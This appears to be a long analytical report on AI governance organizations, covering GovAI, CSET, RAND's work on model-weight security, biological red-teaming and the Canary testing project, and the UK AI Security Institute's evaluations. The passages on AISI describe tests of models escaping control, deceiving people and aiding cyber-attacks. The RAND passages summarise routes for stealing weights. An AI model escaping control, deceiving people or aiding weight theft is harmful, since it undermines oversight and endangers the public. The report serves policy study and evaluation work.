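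Luca Righetti, who started the threat modelling team, wrote a report that turned such a question into an estimate a regulator or company could use. An AI system's score on a test of biological weapons knowledge does not measure how many people might die, so Righetti combined historical cases, expert estimates and base rates in a simple model. If AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, he estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 per cent to 1.0 per cent. That would mean 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which he valued at roughly $100 billion. The estimate implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085).

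Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and reached similar middle estimates, but all were very uncertain, so the figure of $100 billion a year is shaky. An official can still compare it with the cost of a safeguard or dispute one of the assumptions behind it, which a test score alone would not allow.

Race dynamics also became a workstream, but more of the original question was lost. Dafoe had asked how much danger a race between companies or states would add. In 2025 five GovAI researchers studied company policies that allow weaker safeguards once a competitor has released a comparable model. A company's safety team can rewrite such a clause, and GovAI plans further work on the subject. But the new question leaves out governments, armies and treaties, so answering it would do little to explain the race that worried Dafoe most.

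### CSET and its readers in Washington

CSET had a definite audience from the start. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy made a five-year, $55 million grant to launch the center (*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*). That averages $11 million a year, which GovAI's spending did not reach until 2025.

Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it believed that American security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority. It argued that a lead over rivals does not prevent accidents, and that pursuing one single-mindedly could encourage an arms race or tempt a state to strike first. The argument drew on *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy whom Dafoe thanks in his agenda. Open Philanthropy hoped that better advice would make officials take such dangers seriously.

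CSET's goals were more practical. Its staff would track technology abroad, with a focus on "countries of interest to U.S. policy communities", write briefings with practical options, and train people for policy jobs. Jason Matheny, the founding director, had run the research agency of the American intelligence services. He hired Dewey Murdick, a data scientist who had worked there, and William Hannas, formerly the lead China science analyst at the CIA's open-source intelligence unit. Other founding staff came from the Pentagon, the National Security Council and Harvard's cybersecurity project.

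A center with those readers had good reason to study talent, chips and China, because officials in Washington decide who gets a visa, which chips a company may export and how much to spend on training engineers. CSET published *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* and *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* in 2019, the brief on the chip industry's workforce in 2020, and work on visa restrictions on Chinese students in 2021. In each case, a department could change the policy and researchers could count the people involved, whereas no department is responsible for the question of whether a race grows more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks.

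The founding members' backgrounds influenced the research, as did its audience. Hannas and Murdick would probably have studied Chinese science and large datasets wherever they worked, and Helen Toner had spent time in Beijing studying Chinese AI as a GovAI affiliate. But Matheny chose these people to advise security officials, so the influence of their skills is hard to separate from that of the audience's interests.

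This work was in tension with the reason for the grant, because figures on engineers and chips are easy to turn into a ranking of countries. Officials who already care about being ahead will read them that way. CSET did keep some staff on the problem that motivated the grant. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $2 million over two years, awarded in November 2019, for a team on AI and cybersecurity. One of the team's four subjects was the risk of accidents in cyber operations. A smaller Hewlett grant in 2024 mentions international cooperation on AI alongside competition.

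CSET also had more secure funding than a new think tank usually has. Good Ventures lists a further $8 million for general support in January 2021, and its *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists another $38.9 million that August. These grants bring Open Philanthropy's total to about $102 million, though CSET reported the last one as $42 million. In 2019 Open Philanthropy had warned that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He has since become president of RAND, and by early 2026 Toner, who also sits on GovAI's board, was CSET's interim executive director.

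### Later and smaller organizations

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found an audience in the UK government. Its report *Future Proof* (2021) proposed ways to make the country more resilient to several kinds of extreme risk. Toby Ord, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, all connected with GovAI, wrote the chapter on AI with three others. Officials who plan for pandemics and floods already have procedures for rare disasters, so the Centre did not need to persuade them to create a new category of risk.

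The Institute for Law & AI began as the Legal Priorities Project, which published a research agenda in January 2021. Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author of GovAI's windfall clause, was one of the agenda's ten authors. A later literature review by the institute starts with work on the "technical landscape" of advanced AI, the same name Dafoe gave the first cluster in his agenda. The shared label suggests some influence, although O'Keefe and others could have brought the phrase from GovAI to the institute without anyone consulting Dafoe's agenda again.

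Three more groups each focused on a narrower part of the field. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which began inside the research group Rethink Priorities in 2023, concentrates on American policy and has studied AI chip smuggling. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction, set up a technical governance team in 2024. The team works on how states could verify an agreement to limit AI development. Forethought, which launched in Oxford in 2025, studies how to prepare for very rapid AI progress, including the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power.

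### AI at established think tanks

Older foreign policy institutions could add AI to their existing technology programmes, as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) did. CNAS, a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy, had published Danzig's *Technology Roulette*, and according to GovAI it held a workshop on AI and international stability with the Future of Humanity Institute in January 2020. Its interest in AI therefore predates ChatGPT by several years and came partly through the same people as GovAI's.

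Its Technology and National Security Program covers AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, and aims to secure "America's edge" while managing the risks. That aim affects how its staff handle an agenda item. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) applied the measurement of capabilities to China's seven leading AI developers. He argued that Western researchers and regulators had concentrated on American systems and so given Chinese developers "a free pass". As an example of the danger, he reported that agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions.

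Remler used to write AI policy at the State Department, and his recommendations are close to a to-do list for officials. He addresses each of the six to a named part of the US government. For instance, he recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release.

Coefficient Giving paid for the study and, under its old name, for outreach on Danzig's report. It has therefore supported both a warning against fixating on superiority and a programme devoted to keeping America's lead. The two have some common ground, because Remler also objects to the habit of ranking countries. He argues that a Chinese system that can run a cyberattack is dangerous whether or not an American one is better. But he thinks the most serious risks come from the Chinese political system, while Danzig and Dafoe were concerned with what rivalry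 does to both sides.

### Why some questions lasted

The questions that became workstreams at these organizations mostly met three conditions: a decision-maker wanted the answer, researchers could get data, and the result suited a format that institutions already published. AI-assisted bioweapons met all three by 2025. Companies and regulators had to set thresholds, researchers had test results and expert surveys, and the output could be a report with a number in it. AI talent also met all three in 2019, when the reader was an immigration official. Dafoe's positive visions met none, because no office needed one for a decision, no dataset would show whether it was right, and an essay on a good future does not resemble a policy brief or a conference paper.

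Questions with only some of these advantages tended to continue in a reduced or altered form. The windfall clause was a specific proposal that could be published, but no company had to decide whether to sign it. GovAI credits it with inspiring the Shared Prosperity Initiative at the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and nonprofits. Its agenda was about how companies could design AI to be better for workers, which is a different question from who should receive a company's windfall profits. GovAI's own work on the subject shrank to one research report in 2025, a summary of it and a magazine article.

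This explanation was drawn from the cases it is meant to explain, so it needs testing on one that seems not to fit, such as cooperative AI. In 2020 Dafoe and co-authors, including several DeepMind researchers, published a list of open problems in building AI systems that can find ways to benefit jointly, in settings from motorway driving to arms control. No minister or company had a decision that depended on the answers. Yet the paper led to a $15 million foundation for the subject, as Garfinkel reported a year later, and researchers were still publishing on it in 2025.

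The other two conditions do hold, since machine learning researchers can generate their own data by letting AI agents interact and can present the results at conferences. The work lacked only a decision-maker who would use the results, and a donor funded it without needing them. MIRI's research on verification is in the same position, because no governments are yet negotiating the kind of agreement it is meant for. Research can therefore go ahead before any decision-maker wants the results, but it then depends on a donor willing to pay for it.

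## RAND's frontier AI security research after 2023

Government contracts bring in most of RAND's income, so it needed donors less than a new think tank does. But federal departments fund research on their own questions, and in early 2023 few were asking how to prevent the theft of private companies' AI models. Philanthropic money let RAND study such questions before any official commissioned the work. Much of that money came as gifts that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend at his discretion.

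### Matheny and the new centers

Matheny went from CSET to the Biden White House, where he held several senior posts between March 2021 and June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He became president of RAND in July 2022 and appeared in that role as a witness before the House Science Committee (2023) in June 2023.

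By September 2023, RAND had a center for AI policy, the Center for Technology and Security Policy, which it later called the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP). Its director, Jeff Alstott, testified to a Senate subcommittee that month. The Meselson Center, under Sella Nevo, worked on biological threats. Both centers belonged to a new division for global and emerging risks.

The Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) has since succeeded them, and RAND says it builds on the work of both. The change probably came in 2025 or later, because Longterm Wiki, an online reference work about AI risk, lists a $1 million grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 under the older name, in its entry *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*.

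CAST's page lists no director or staff total. A headcount would be hard to compare with GovAI's 40 full-time staff because CAST draws on researchers across RAND and students at RAND's graduate school, and many of its jobs can be part-time. CAST recruits under its own name and has inherited several years of publications, so its work counts as a programme on the four-grade scale. It doesn't count as a mandate because, although RAND runs research centers for federal departments, it started much of CAST's research on its own initiative, with donors' support.

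ChatGPT's release may explain the timing of TASP, which appeared within a year of it, when many institutions were adding AI work. The earlier career of RAND's president, Matheny, better explains the emphasis on security. He had led a center on the security effects of AI from 2019 until he joined the White House in 2021, so his interest in the subject predated the release.

### Gifts without a research question

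Open Philanthropy funded CSET while Matheny led it, and began funding his work at RAND less than a year after he arrived there. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* describes a first gift of $5.5 million and cites his record in government and at CSET as a reason for it. Matheny used the money to start a training programme and a research fund.

The second gift was nearly twice as large. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists RAND's graduate school and a new center for China studies among the things he spent it on. The $2.5 million gift that followed, described in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* (2024), again went to the training programme and research fund. Of the six gifts in the table, only the $6 million described in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation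 — Technology and Security Policy Center* (2024) went entirely to the AI center.

| Date | Amount | What Matheny spent it on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Training programme, research fund | Good Ventures |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same two, the graduate school, a China center | Good Ventures |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training programme, research fund | Good Ventures |
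| July 2024 | $5 million | Several initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four as in October 2023 | Good Ventures |
| **Total** | **$32 million** | | |

The July 2024 figure is inferred. Open Philanthropy lists an undated $5 million gift called "Emerging Technology Initiatives (2024)", and the announcement of the August gift refers to one made in July. No other known gift matches the July one.

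The total covers only gifts from Open Philanthropy's AI budget. Open Philanthropy also recommended $14 million for Matheny to spend on biosecurity, which brings the sum to $46 million. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, which draws on tax filings, counts $39.3 million from Good Ventures in nine grants over 2023 and 2024. The AI gifts announced for those years add up to $29.5 million, or $43.5 million with the undated biosecurity gift. Payment in instalments and grants missing from the table could explain some of the gap. By either count, Good Ventures was by far RAND's largest foundation donor. Its $39.3 million was 79 per cent of the grants Grantable found for 2020 to 2024, which exclude government contracts.

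RAND researchers who want to study something outside an existing contract usually have to persuade a client to pay for it. Matheny could decide to pay for such work from the president's fund instead. He could also fund work whose results would be inconvenient to a government department, or work intended first for company security chiefs rather than officials.

The same freedom let Matheny spend some of the money outside the AI agenda. The gifts came from Open Philanthropy's budget for risks from advanced AI, but he put part of them into a graduate school and research on China. Good Ventures ties only $6 million of the $32 million, or 19 per cent, to TASP by name. The research fund may have paid for much more AI work, but the announcements do not connect gifts to particular reports. The announcements are also only a rough guide to spending. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology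 Initiatives (2025)* (2025) repeats the list from October 2023 and still describes the China center as new, 19 months later.

Open Philanthropy kept some influence over RAND because it could decline to make the next gift. Luke Muehlhauser, whom Dafoe thanks in his agenda, recommended at least four of the six gifts. The gifts came one to nine months apart, which gave him regular chances to judge how Matheny had used the money. A single $32 million grant would have given RAND more independence and more certainty about whom it could hire.

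### Five levels of protection for model weights

In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues called for strong information security around dangerous models but did not work out what that would require. Nevo, Alstott and four co-authors set out the requirements a year later in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report based on published research and interviews with specialists.

*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 distinct ways an attacker might obtain a model's weights, sorted into nine groups. Some, such as password theft, are threats to any office network. Others involve physical entry, tampering with suppliers' equipment, or bribing and threatening staff. Protection against one route may do nothing about another. Encryption, for example, does little to stop an employee who has permission to open the file.

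Nevo and colleagues then considered which of these routes different attackers could use. A criminal looking for quick money and a state intelligence service might both start with a stolen password, but only the state can spend years placing an agent inside the company. The report defines five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before.

| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop |
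|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Nevo and colleagues proposed a set of protections for each level as a starting point for discussion. Companies could adopt several of the most urgent measures immediately, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access, and paying outsiders to attempt a break-in. But Nevo and colleagues expected Level 5 to need years of investment and help from government security agencies.

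The levels made this agenda item more specific than a general call for strong security, so a board can ask its security chief which level the company has reached and what the next one would cost. The numbered levels look more precise than the feasibility estimates behind them. Companies rarely publish details of thefts, and intelligence services do not publish their methods, so Nevo and colleagues had to rely heavily on the judgement of experts, who did not always agree.

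The scale also measures only how hard a model is to steal, not how much protection a given model needs. Google DeepMind partly addresses this second question in its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, by recommending RAND levels according to what a model can do. Because the company names RAND's levels, this is much better evidence of influence than a similar choice of subject would be, though it does not show that the company has reached those levels.

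By 2025 RAND was working on how to get companies to adopt such protections. Longterm Wiki's *RAND Corporation* lists *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report from October 2025 with seven authors. Only one of them, Henry Bradley, had also worked on the 2024 report. RAND had therefore continued the work with a mostly new team, which is better evidence of a lasting programme than a second report by the same people would have been.

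CAST now describes its work on AI security more broadly than Nevo and colleagues did. The work covers how to protect frontier systems, what those systems can do in a cyberattack, and how this might affect strategy between states. An AI system that is good at breaking into networks makes every other company's weights harder to protect. A security level defined by what human attackers could do in 2024 may therefore need revision as criminals acquire tools that only states had before.

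### Testing whether AI helps plan a biological attack

RAND's best-known work on the misuse of AI is *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a January 2024 red-team study by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest. Small teams played malicious non-state groups and planned a biological attack in one of several scenarios. Some teams could use only the internet, while others also had a large language model. Experts then scored how workable each plan was. The study involved no laboratory work.

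*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, published by RAND in 2024, found no statistically significant difference in viability between attack plans made with a language model and those made without one. The models' problematic answers mostly resembled material already online. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk, and advised continued monitoring because the technology was moving quickly.

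This design was a large improvement on asking a chatbot alarming questions and publishing the replies. It compared the model with what people could do anyway, which is the comparison a regulator needs. But only about a dozen teams took part in the main comparison, and an exercise of that size can miss a real effect. Suppose four teams work without a model and eight with one, and s is the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how widely teams differ for other reasons. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is s × √(1/4 + 1/8), or about 0.61s. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, with ten degrees of freedom, the difference has to exceed 2.23 times that error to count as significant:

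2.23 × 0.61s ≈ 1.4s

With so few teams, the test would usually show no significant difference even if a model raised the average score by one standard deviation. A null result therefore rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

The study also covered only planning, not the practical work of making a weapon, where many would-be attackers might fail. It tested models from 2023, which later systems have far surpassed, so its finding is now a historical baseline. Its method remains useful because others can repeat the comparison with newer models and more teams.

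RAND's later work was less reassuring. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey criticised how developers assessed their own models. Developers often assumed that making a biological weapon takes hands-on skill that nobody can put into words. Brent and McKelvey argued that models can describe more of this skill than developers assumed, and that existing tests therefore understated the risk.

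The two papers do not flatly contradict each other. Brent and McKelvey assessed the guidance that models released in 2024 could give, but they did not run a controlled comparison of teams with and without AI. Their argument is a good reason to doubt a reassuring test, but it does not measure how much more likely an attack has become. GovAI attempted this in its estimate of deaths from AI-assisted epidemics, which relies on much more guesswork.

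The same year, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience compared specialised AI tools for biological research by how susceptible each was to misuse and how easily anyone could obtain it. Tests on chatbots would not cover many of these tools, which come from university laboratories as often as from frontier AI companies.

### What CAST studies now

RAND lists eight research areas for the center. AI security continues the work on model weights, and "AIxBio" continues the work on biological misuse. A third area covers how much computing power frontier AI needs and how governments could use computing power as a policy tool. Dafoe had wanted researchers to measure computing power as an input to progress, and RAND added the question of control. Related work covers AI's demand for energy, and another group develops and criticises legal and policy options.

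Two of the areas, resilience to biological disasters and mirror life, are not specific to AI. The first includes the early detection of new pathogens. Mirror life is a possible form of life built from mirror-image molecules that might endanger people, animals and plants. CAST probably covers these areas because the Meselson Center was one of its predecessors. In the eighth area, "AI Analysts", RAND staff are developing AI systems to carry out CAST's own research faster and on a larger scale.

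RAND also studies concerns about advanced AI other than theft and misuse. Longterm Wiki's list of RAND reports from 2025 includes one by Jim Mitre, Michael Horowitz and others on the race to build artificial general intelligence and its effects on international security, and one by Michael Vermeer on technical options for countering a "rogue AI". Dafoe had asked about both races and misaligned systems. A defence institution can readily study these because it already studies arms races and emergencies. None of CAST's eight areas covers how to share the wealth from AI.

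### Canary

CAST also runs Canary, a joint project with METR on testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR studies whether AI systems can act as autonomous agents, while RAND concentrates on what people could misuse them for.

The Audacious Project, a funding collaborative based at the conference organization TED, raised about $38 million for Canary in 2024, including roughly $17 million for METR. If the rest went to RAND, its share was about $21 million, or two thirds of what Matheny received in the six AI gifts. The collaborative's members include MacKenzie Scott, the Skoll Foundation and the Gates Foundation, so RAND's testing work depends less on Moskovitz and Tuna than its earlier AI research did. Some of Moskovitz and Tuna's money may still reach the testing work, since RAND's *Canary* mentions additional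 support for related research from RAND's discretionary funds.

The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) describes a plan to develop better tests, use them on models, and share the findings with policymakers and other researchers. The partners want any new AI system to be able, by 2027, to undergo a rigorous safety evaluation before release. They had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and AISI was using METR's open-source software.

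Matheny described Canary as RAND's first project to apply its methods to frontier systems "while still in development". Testing at that stage could be far more useful, because the developer can still change the model or delay its release, but it also gives the developer more power over the tester. RAND and METR have no legal right to see an unreleased model, so they need the company's cooperation. Their 2027 aim is to make evaluation possible, but a company could still refuse one, or release its model after a worrying result, unless a law prevented it.

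RAND's standing may help it get AI companies to cooperate, since a company that wants government contracts has some reason to work with an institution that officials already trust. But RAND also advises those officials on how to regulate AI companies, and its advice to the White House in 2023 drew it into a dispute about who funded its work.

### The dispute over the executive order

Section 4 of President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, the protection of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. This turned parts of three agenda items into official duties: registration and reporting, securing weights, and testing for dangerous capabilities.

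That December, Politico reported that RAND had played a central part in the order. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny about the article in a letter the committee published (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz's account of the article, RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4. Matheny had acknowledged days before the signing that RAND was helping. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

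These accounts are compatible, since a think tank can write its initial recommendations as draft text. They differ on how much of that text survived, which only a comparison of RAND's drafts with the final order could settle. Cruz said that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott had made to the Senate in September, about six weeks before the signing. But if RAND was already working with the White House by then, Alstott may have been recommending measures that officials had decided to adopt. The match would be much stronger evidence of RAND's influence if he had published the same list a year earlier.

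Cruz also argued that AI companies stood to gain from the order and had ties to RAND. He noted that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million for AI work in 2023, which matches the total of the first two gifts in the table. He pointed out that Matheny sat on the board of Horizon, whose fellows RAND hosts, and that Tasha McCauley, a RAND adjunct, had been on OpenAI's board until November 2023.

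Some of Cruz's other claims were wrong or out of date. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, but its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which is a conflict of interest, but not the one Cruz described. Cruz also wrote in September 2024 that Matheny was a member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Anthropic says Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. But he had been a member when RAND was advising on the order.

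The letter's broadest accusation was that RAND had helped the administration censor social media and was now helping it control speech through AI. Cruz cited two Department of Homeland Security contracts for research on misinformation. The department awarded them in September 2021 and June 2022, before Matheny became RAND's president and before the first of the AI gifts, so they are poor evidence about the motives behind TASP's advice on model weights and safety tests.

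DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) reported a related concern from the House Science Committee, which had written about how the National Institute of Standards and Technology was choosing its AI safety research. The article linked this to RAND's possible influence. The order had given the agency new work on testing, so an adviser who helped draft it might also benefit from the research money that followed, which would be a conflict of interest even if every clause was sensible.

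In 2026 the Washington Examiner reported on further documents about Matheny's time in the White House. He had brought in Ben Buchanan from Georgetown's CSET to work on AI policy, under a law that lets the government borrow staff from universities. The university kept paying Buchanan, but the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers, not CSET's donors, covered his salary. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper cautioned that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

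That caution applies to RAND as well. Matheny had been a senior technology adviser in the same White House until June 2022, so officials there would have had good reason to consult him even without Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND. The gifts more plausibly affected how much help he could offer. An administration writing a long order in a hurry needs people to draft text, and philanthropic money could pay for their time without a government contract.

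President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duties after less than 15 months.

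## From the UK Frontier AI Taskforce to the AI Security Institute

British ministers hired researchers to test models inside government and asked companies for access, but never imposed a reporting duty like the one in President Biden's order. The researchers now work for the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has had four names since April 2023.

### Four names in 22 months

| Name | Remit | Money | Research staff |
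|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Taskforce, April 2023 | AI safety, AI in public services, national AI capability | £100 million to start | One frontier AI researcher in the department by June |
| Frontier AI Taskforce, September 2023 | Mainly testing for risks at the frontier | The same £100 million | A team with over 50 years' combined experience |
| AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Testing, safety research, sharing information | The Taskforce's 2024–25 budget, repeated yearly to 2030 if still needed | Over 30 by May 2024 |
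| AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Research on six kinds of serious risk, and on ways to reduce them | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Over 100 |

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Michelle Donelan, his technology secretary, first wanted a body that would promote AI as well as test it. Donelan explained the government's motive in her foreword to the institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), where she called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The dates fit her account, since the 2023 papers by Shevlane and Anderljung and their colleagues came out one and three months after the April announcement and can't have prompted it unless officials had seen drafts.

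The papers could still have influenced how the Taskforce spent its money. Shevlane and colleagues had asked whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it would tend to. Six months later, Donelan's department planned to study the "abilities and tendencies" that might lead to loss of control. By October 2023, four of Shevlane's co-authors had ties to the Taskforce. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano sat on its advisory board, Divya Siddarth was due to join on secondment, and Jade Leung had joined the staff. But the ideas could also have come from ARC Evals, a nonprofit that later became METR. It had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic and was one of the Taskforce's first partners.

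Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June 2023 and announced the second name, the Frontier AI Taskforce, that September. In the Taskforce's first progress report, he argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, or companies would be "marking their own homework". He also announced the first partnerships, without giving contract values. Before the Bletchley summit, ARC Evals would assess risks just beyond the current frontier. The Taskforce would also work with Redwood Research and with Jeff Alstott and Christopher Mouton at RAND. Trail of Bits, a security company, would study AI and cyber-attacks. Siddarth and Saffron Huang, who had founded the Collective Intelligence Project to develop new ways of governing technology, would build tests of social effects. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, would connect the Taskforce with other scientists.

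Three of the seven people on Hogarth's first advisory board held national security posts, including the director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. The government's interest in security was therefore visible about 17 months before the institute's name included the word "security".

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, ministers made the Taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The department kept the work on public services and national capability, so the institute dealt only with safety. The founding paper went to Parliament with a promise of funding, so it meets the conditions for a mandate on two agenda items, measuring capabilities and testing for dangerous capabilities.

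By May 2024, when it announced an office in San Francisco, the AI Security Institute had tested a model before its release. The institute says its annual budget has since reached £66 million. Its American equivalent receives about $10 million, roughly an eighth as much, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports a further £120 million, which would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60 per cent if it covers three years.

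### Six risks, and how staff chose them

By May 2025 the institute had an agenda document of its own. In the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, staff gave three considerations for choosing what to study:

- The risk could cause severe and widespread harm, or threaten national security.
- The most advanced AI makes the risk particularly worse.
- A government-backed research organization is best placed to deliver the solution.

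AISI's third consideration is a government version of Dafoe's advice to choose neglected questions that suit the researcher's skills. Unlike a university, the government can give testers secret information about weapons and hostile states, so AISI has an advantage on questions that require it.

The table matches the six risk domains to the founding paper and to the twelve agenda items.

| Domain in 2025 | What AISI wants to know | Nearest heading in 2023 | Nearest agenda item |
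|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | How much AI helps people attack computer systems | Dual-use capabilities | Testing for dangerous capabilities |
| Dual-use science | Whether people could misuse AI that is good at science | Dual-use capabilities | Testing for dangerous capabilities |
| Criminal misuse | Which crimes AI makes easier than the internet already does | Dual-use capabilities, in part | None |
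| Autonomous systems | Whether AI could escape human control, and would tend to | Loss of control | Testing for dangerous capabilities |
| Societal resilience | What goes wrong as people and businesses come to rely on AI | Societal impacts | None |
| Human influence | How far AI can manipulate or deceive people | Societal impacts; dual-use capabilities | Concentration of power, in part |

Half the domains come under one item, testing for dangerous capabilities. Two more teams work on measurement itself, and one of them hopes to predict what a new model can do before anyone tests it. Such prediction is a small part of Dafoe's question about forecasting.

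AISI's work on human influence only loosely matches Dafoe's concerns. Dafoe feared that social manipulation would help elites keep power, whereas AISI mostly studies individuals in a laboratory. In one experiment, a player acting as a detective chats with another player and tries to work out that player's gender. The other player is instructed either to tell the truth or to deceive. Researchers can give either role to a chatbot to measure how well it lies or spots lies. They will learn little from the results about whether a government could use such a system on a whole population.

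Some other agenda items have a smaller place in the institute's work. One planned study is about how AI will change the balance between cyber attackers and defenders, a question Garfinkel and Dafoe examined in 2019. After the Seoul summit in 2024, Ilott and Leung reported that AISI was helping to turn an agreement among 28 international partners into specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. That work is close to the later agenda item on acceptable risk. Donelan addressed concentration of power in one sentence of her foreword, warning that AI could put unaccountable power "into the hands of a few". Neither the 2023 testing priorities nor the six domains of 2025 include the topic, so it counts only as a mention.

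AISI expects to have an effect by briefing officials in the UK, the US and other governments ("state awareness"), by turning findings into standards and persuading developers and governments to adopt them ("international protocols"), and by testing companies' models and advising them on fixes (as an "independent technical partner to labs"). All three depend on others choosing to act on its findings.

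### What changed with the name

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, announced the institute's present name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025. He said that its work would not change and that the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, objected that the government had removed bias from the institute's scope.

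The two documents support Birtwistle on scope. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned tests for biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms and effects on democracy, and named the Ada Lovelace Institute among the bodies whose research it would build on. None of these four subjects appears in the May 2025 research objectives. AISI's work on societal resilience covers other dangers, such as excessive reliance on AI, unstable markets, job losses and failures in critical infrastructure.

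Kyle's claim is more accurate as a description of the institute's earlier work. Its first published results, in May 2024, covered cyber-attacks, chemical and biological risks, safeguards and autonomous systems. Bias was already a low priority in practice, and the new name made that official. The department handles bias elsewhere, as a minister told Parliament, but AISI is the part of government that sees models before release. Other officials could normally test a model for discrimination only once the public was using it.

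AISI made criminal misuse a separate area of work, with help from the Home Office and law enforcement. In one set of tests, government partners and AISI staff collected requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors. They reworded the requests to make a large dataset, gave it to several models, and had another model grade each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. Many substantial replies would suggest that a developer had trained its model poorly to refuse, but would not show that a criminal could use the advice. Staff acknowledged that the tests measured only whether models complied with single text requests.

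Embezzlement fits AISI's own considerations poorly, since it rarely threatens national security or causes widespread harm. Large-scale fraud would fit better. The government partners' needs probably influenced the choice of domain more than any agenda document did, because none of the twelve items covers ordinary crime.

### How a question about hacking becomes a test

Shevlane and colleagues named cyber-attacks as one way a model could cause extreme harm, but someone still had to decide what to measure. The AI Security Institute does this in stages:

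1. Staff work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research to describe scenarios in which AI helps someone do serious damage, for instance to critical infrastructure.
2. They work out what a model would have to be able to do in each scenario, and how much skill its user would need.
3. They write tasks that require those abilities, with the hardest calling for roughly an expert's skill. By May 2025 they had more than 80 automated tests, covering subjects such as finding software flaws, gathering intelligence and developing malware.
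4. Teams of cyber and AI specialists direct the model by hand, which AISI calls expert probing. They look for the limit of what it can do and for the least human help it needs to finish a task.
5. They put the model in a simulated network, called a cyber range, where it has to complete a sequence of steps like those in a real attack.

Automated tests are quick enough to run in the short time before a release, but they often understate what a model can do. A skilled attacker would try different prompts, supply better tools and step in when the model got stuck. Experts can probe a model in the same way, but this takes much more staff time.

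A separate team works on getting the best performance out of a model, because a poor set-up can make a dangerous model look harmless. In 2025 the team's software agent had the best results on Cybench, a public set of hacking problems.

The simulated networks test whether an AI agent can complete a whole attack, which tests of separate tasks cannot measure. AISI planned them in its 2025 agenda, and by 2026 it was using one that divides an attack into 32 steps. If an agent has the same chance of completing each step, and the steps are independent, raising that chance from 95 to 99 per cent raises its chance of completing the whole attack from 19 per cent (0.95³²) to 72 per cent (0.99³²). A test of single steps would show only a gain of four percentage points.

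In practice, the steps of an attack are not independent, because an agent can go back and try another route, or fail at the same obstacle on every attempt. Testers therefore learn more by recording how far each attempt gets than by counting only complete attacks. They also need to know how well the simulated network was defended, since an agent that can break into an undefended network may be caught quickly in a defended one.

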